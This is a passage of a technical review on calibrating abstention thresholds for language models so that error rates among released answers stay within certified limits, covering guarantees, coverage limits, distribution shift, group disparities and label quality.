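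Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that selective risk is more useful than the joint error rate, since everyone can see whether the system answered. A person who has received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The joint error rate suits an operator who pays for each error and cares about the total. The routing experiment with CalibSFT used a limit on this kind of error rate.

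A method's name doesn't always show which error it limits. Kotte and Salem et al. both call their procedures conformal risk control, but the procedures limit selective risk.

Guarantees also differ in how they account for an unlucky calibration set. Learn then Test checks each threshold by testing the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold it selects keeps the risk within the limit. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the error is within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so an individual operator's error rate may be well above it.

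Two recent methods are meant to guarantee that selective risk stays within a limit α on average. Both use a total that adds α for each released right answer and subtracts 1 − α for each released wrong one, so at a 20% limit, four right answers offset one wrong one. Selective risk is within the limit exactly when the expected total isn't negative. The earlier method, linear expectation constraints (LEC), chose the loosest threshold with a total of at least 1 on the calibration set. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a constructed case with 25 calibration questions in which this rule gives an error rate of 20.8% against a limit of 20%. The paper's own method starts from a threshold with a certified surplus and loosens it by a limited number of steps, so that the surplus covers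 the most the extra answers could subtract from the total.

Lin and Dong also require a positive balance at every stricter threshold, which rules out thresholds that pass only because of a lucky run of correct answers. Their guarantee is weaker because it holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

| Method | Error it limits | When the promise holds |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Joint error rate | On average over calibration sets |
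| Learn then Test | Selective risk, among others | For the threshold in use, with probability 1 − δ |
| Dong and Shinnou, with the correction | Selective risk | For the threshold in use, with probability 1 − δ |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Selective risk | On average over calibration sets, once a separate 1 − δ test has certified the starting surplus |
| Lin and Dong | Selective risk | On average, as the calibration set grows without limit |

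Lin and Dong compared several rules using the same answers and confidence scores. The table shows averages over two models with a 15% limit on selective risk. CoQA contains conversations about a text, and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions.

| Rule for the threshold | Coverage, CoQA | Splits over the limit, CoQA | Coverage, MedMCQA | Splits over the limit, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error at most 15% | 59% | 64% | 64% | 68.5% |
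| Lin and Dong | 46% | 12.5% | 59% | 8% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 39% | 2.5% | 51% | 1.5% |
| Hoeffding's bound | 33% | 0.5% | 45% | 0% |

On these questions, replacing Lin and Dong's rule with a Clopper–Pearson bound lowered coverage by about 7 points. A guarantee about the average doesn't always increase coverage, though. In the tests of Wang, Ye and colleagues, Learn then Test answered more questions than the better version of their method in 51 of 60 comparisons. With a 20% limit, that version answered 77.5% of common-sense questions for a 32-billion-parameter model, and its selective risk was only 7.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, it answered 0.4% of the questions.

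### What better confidence can buy

The guarantees these procedures give hold however poor the confidence scores are. They would hold even if an operator replaced the scores with random numbers, although the system would then release nothing unless its overall error rate was comfortably below the limit. Training therefore doesn't affect a guarantee's validity and can only raise the coverage at which it holds.

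Lin and Dong compared two untrained measures of uncertainty for each model on each dataset. The better measure's AUROC was 0.025 to 0.044 higher, and its coverage at the 15% limit was 3.3 to 3.9 points higher. Selective risk was almost the same for both.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) includes the threshold-setting step in training. It reports significantly better performance than conformal risk control applied to a finished model, but the method doesn't train stated confidence.

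Perfect ranking still leaves some questions unanswered. Let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything, and p the coverage. At most αp of all questions can be released errors. The remaining errors have to be among the withheld answers, which make up a share 1 − p of all questions. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With a base error rate of 40% and a 5% limit on errors among released answers, the system has to leave at least 36.8% of questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, it can release the 60 right answers and three wrong ones, since 3/63 is just under 5%, but a fourth wrong answer would exceed the limit.

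Kotte calculated this floor for several open models and datasets. With a 10% limit, it averages 38% for TriviaQA and 78% for NQ-Open, where the models were wrong 80% of the time. Only more accurate answers lower the floor; more calibration data or a tighter bound doesn't. In the example, reducing the base error from 40% to 30% lowers the floor from 36.8% to 26.3%.

The floor also shows how much ranking could still improve. RLCR and CARE both answered 73.1% of questions correctly in the mathematics tests described earlier, so neither could have answered more than about 77% of them at a 5% error rate. RLCR's C@5 was 0.8% and CARE's was 42.4%. CARE closed more than half of the gap between RLCR and the 77% limit, and better ranking alone could add up to another 34 points.

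### Certificates for stated confidence

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether the confidence models state without being trained to do so is good enough to certify an error rate. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The system passed answers with stated confidence below a threshold to a person. Shen used 200 calibration questions per dataset, the Clopper–Pearson bound, and a correction for the number of thresholds.

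With a 20% limit, three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate.

| Model and questions | Accuracy when always answering | Certified coverage | Errors among released test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Confidence contributed little on ARC-Challenge, because both models would have met the limit by answering every question. TruthfulQA was the only dataset where the system had to withhold answers to get its error rate below 20%, and it deferred more than half of the questions there.

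No combination received a certificate at a 10% limit. The small calibration set explains much of this. The models stated about 20 different confidence values on average. With 20 candidate thresholds, a system that releases all 200 calibration answers passes a 10% limit only if at most eight are wrong. The best model was wrong on about 8% of the science questions, which would be 16 out of 200. It could have passed by releasing fewer answers only if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its AUROC was 0.66.

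Shen also proves that rescaling confidence can't help if it keeps the answers in the same order. In an extreme example, fitting a two-parameter curve to Gemma3-1B's confidence cut its expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC-Challenge from 0.69 to 0.03, but the model's AUROC was 0.52, and it received no certificate. Isotonic regression, a more flexible kind of rescaling, can even leave fewer distinct confidence values to choose from, because it merges neighbouring ones. It left an average of five out of 20.

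Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, failed even to calibrate many of these models. It can move confidence towards or away from 50%, but not from one side of 50% to the other. A model that always states more than 50% and is right only 25% of the time therefore still has an ECE of at least 0.25 after scaling. Eight of the 22 combinations ended up close to this kind of limit.

The certificate covers only the answers the model releases. Certifying the whole system would require the people who handle deferred questions to answer the calibration questions too.

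No published study appears to have certified error rates using confidence trained with a proper scoring rule and compared the results with an untrained baseline. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) certifies models trained only for correctness, but takes confidence from agreement among five sampled answers. The CalibSFT experiments used thresholds chosen with a statistical safety margin, but compared only models with trained confidence.

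The coverage figures of Rodriguez and Rohrbach for 1,000 mathematics problems suggest roughly what such a comparison would find at a 15% limit. After correctness-only training, at least 33.8% of released answers were wrong at every threshold, so the model would almost certainly get no certificate. RLCR could release only one answer within this limit, which is far too few for a certificate. CARE could release 584 answers with at most 58 errors. Even after correcting for 100 thresholds, the upper bound on its error rate is 14.6%, so it could get a certificate with a coverage of about 58%. Whether a model could get a certificate would therefore depend on its training. For CARE, the certificate would lower coverage by up to 16 points from its C@15 in hindsight, which was 74.2%.

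### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset for a 10% limit on the error rate, then applied them to another. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the systems answered almost nothing. In Shen's study, thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge for raw stated confidence led to error rates on TruthfulQA that exceeded the 20% limit for all five models tested, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The separate checker that did worse on NQ-Open than abstaining on every question failed for the same reason.

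In Kotte, adjusting the threshold after each released answer still left 14 of 16 transfers above the limit at every adjustment speed tried. Kotte proves that a method that learns only whether its released answers were right cannot guarantee the limit under arbitrary change unless it never answers. A monitor that also received labels for the withheld answers stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. But someone has to supply those labels, which removes much of the benefit of automatic answers.

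Khosravi and Huo address a related problem, where the model keeps learning after deployment. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. For each candidate threshold, the method keeps a running score that rises when released answers pass the check and falls when they fail. It uses the loosest threshold whose score is high enough. Under assumptions about how fast the model changes, the failure rate never exceeds the limit plus an allowance that shrinks as more answers are released. The method is mainly useful when the check happens after release, because an operator who could run it earlier would simply block the failures.

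If training kept confidence calibrated on new questions, releasing only answers with confidence of at least 0.95 would keep their error rate at or below 5%, whatever the mix of questions. A certificate doesn't measure this benefit. Current training doesn't achieve it, since even RLCR remained poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets.

### When some groups get more errors

A limit on the overall error rate can allow a much higher rate for some users. Suppose 80% of released answers are to easy questions and 2% of those are wrong, while 17% of the answers to hard questions are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but someone who asks only hard questions gets wrong answers at more than three times that rate. If half of the released answers were to hard questions, the overall rate would rise to 9.5%.

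When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of groups between calibration and testing, a single threshold exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. Their remedy is to certify a separate threshold for each group, which requires more data. With five groups and a 5% limit, each group needs 90 released answers with no errors.

On ARC-Challenge, the group thresholds lowered coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Errors among released answers fell to about 2%, far below the 10% limit, so the method withheld many answers that it could have released while staying within the limit. The groups were levels of difficulty based on the model's own confidence, and the loss of coverage could be different for groups of users or subjects.

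### When the correctness labels are faulty

A certificate limits the rate of answers that are wrong according to the calibration labels. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied systems that turn a question into a database query. The usual labeling method compares the query's result with the expected result on a single database. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table on that database by coincidence, so some wrong answers are labeled correct.

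Liu and colleagues used these labels to certify a joint error rate of 10%. When two database experts judged the answers of two models, the joint error rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The error rate among released answers was even higher, because the system didn't answer every question.

Stricter labels helped only partly. Comparing results on several databases per question raised the measured error rate by 2.7 to 10.2 points across four models. But the experts judged only about 36% of the answers rejected by this test to be wrong. Many of the other rejections came from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the reference queries. The experts also judged 15% to 18% of the answers the test accepted to be wrong.

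Lenient marking may also explain some high coverage figures. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong only 12.5% of the time, and the system could answer every question within a 15% error limit. Kotte required an exact match, and five models of similar size averaged a 44% error rate on the same dataset. Exact matching rejects some right answers, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

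Faulty labels also affect how researchers judge confidence. Liu and colleagues tested scores based on how many sampled queries returned the same result. In all 16 combinations of score and model, the score looked better when the correctness labels came from the same database used to compare the samples. Training with a proper scoring rule has a similar weakness, because it teaches the model to predict the training label. If the calibration set has the same faulty labeling, the confidence can look well calibrated and the threshold can pass its test even though the error rate of the released answers exceeds the certified limit.
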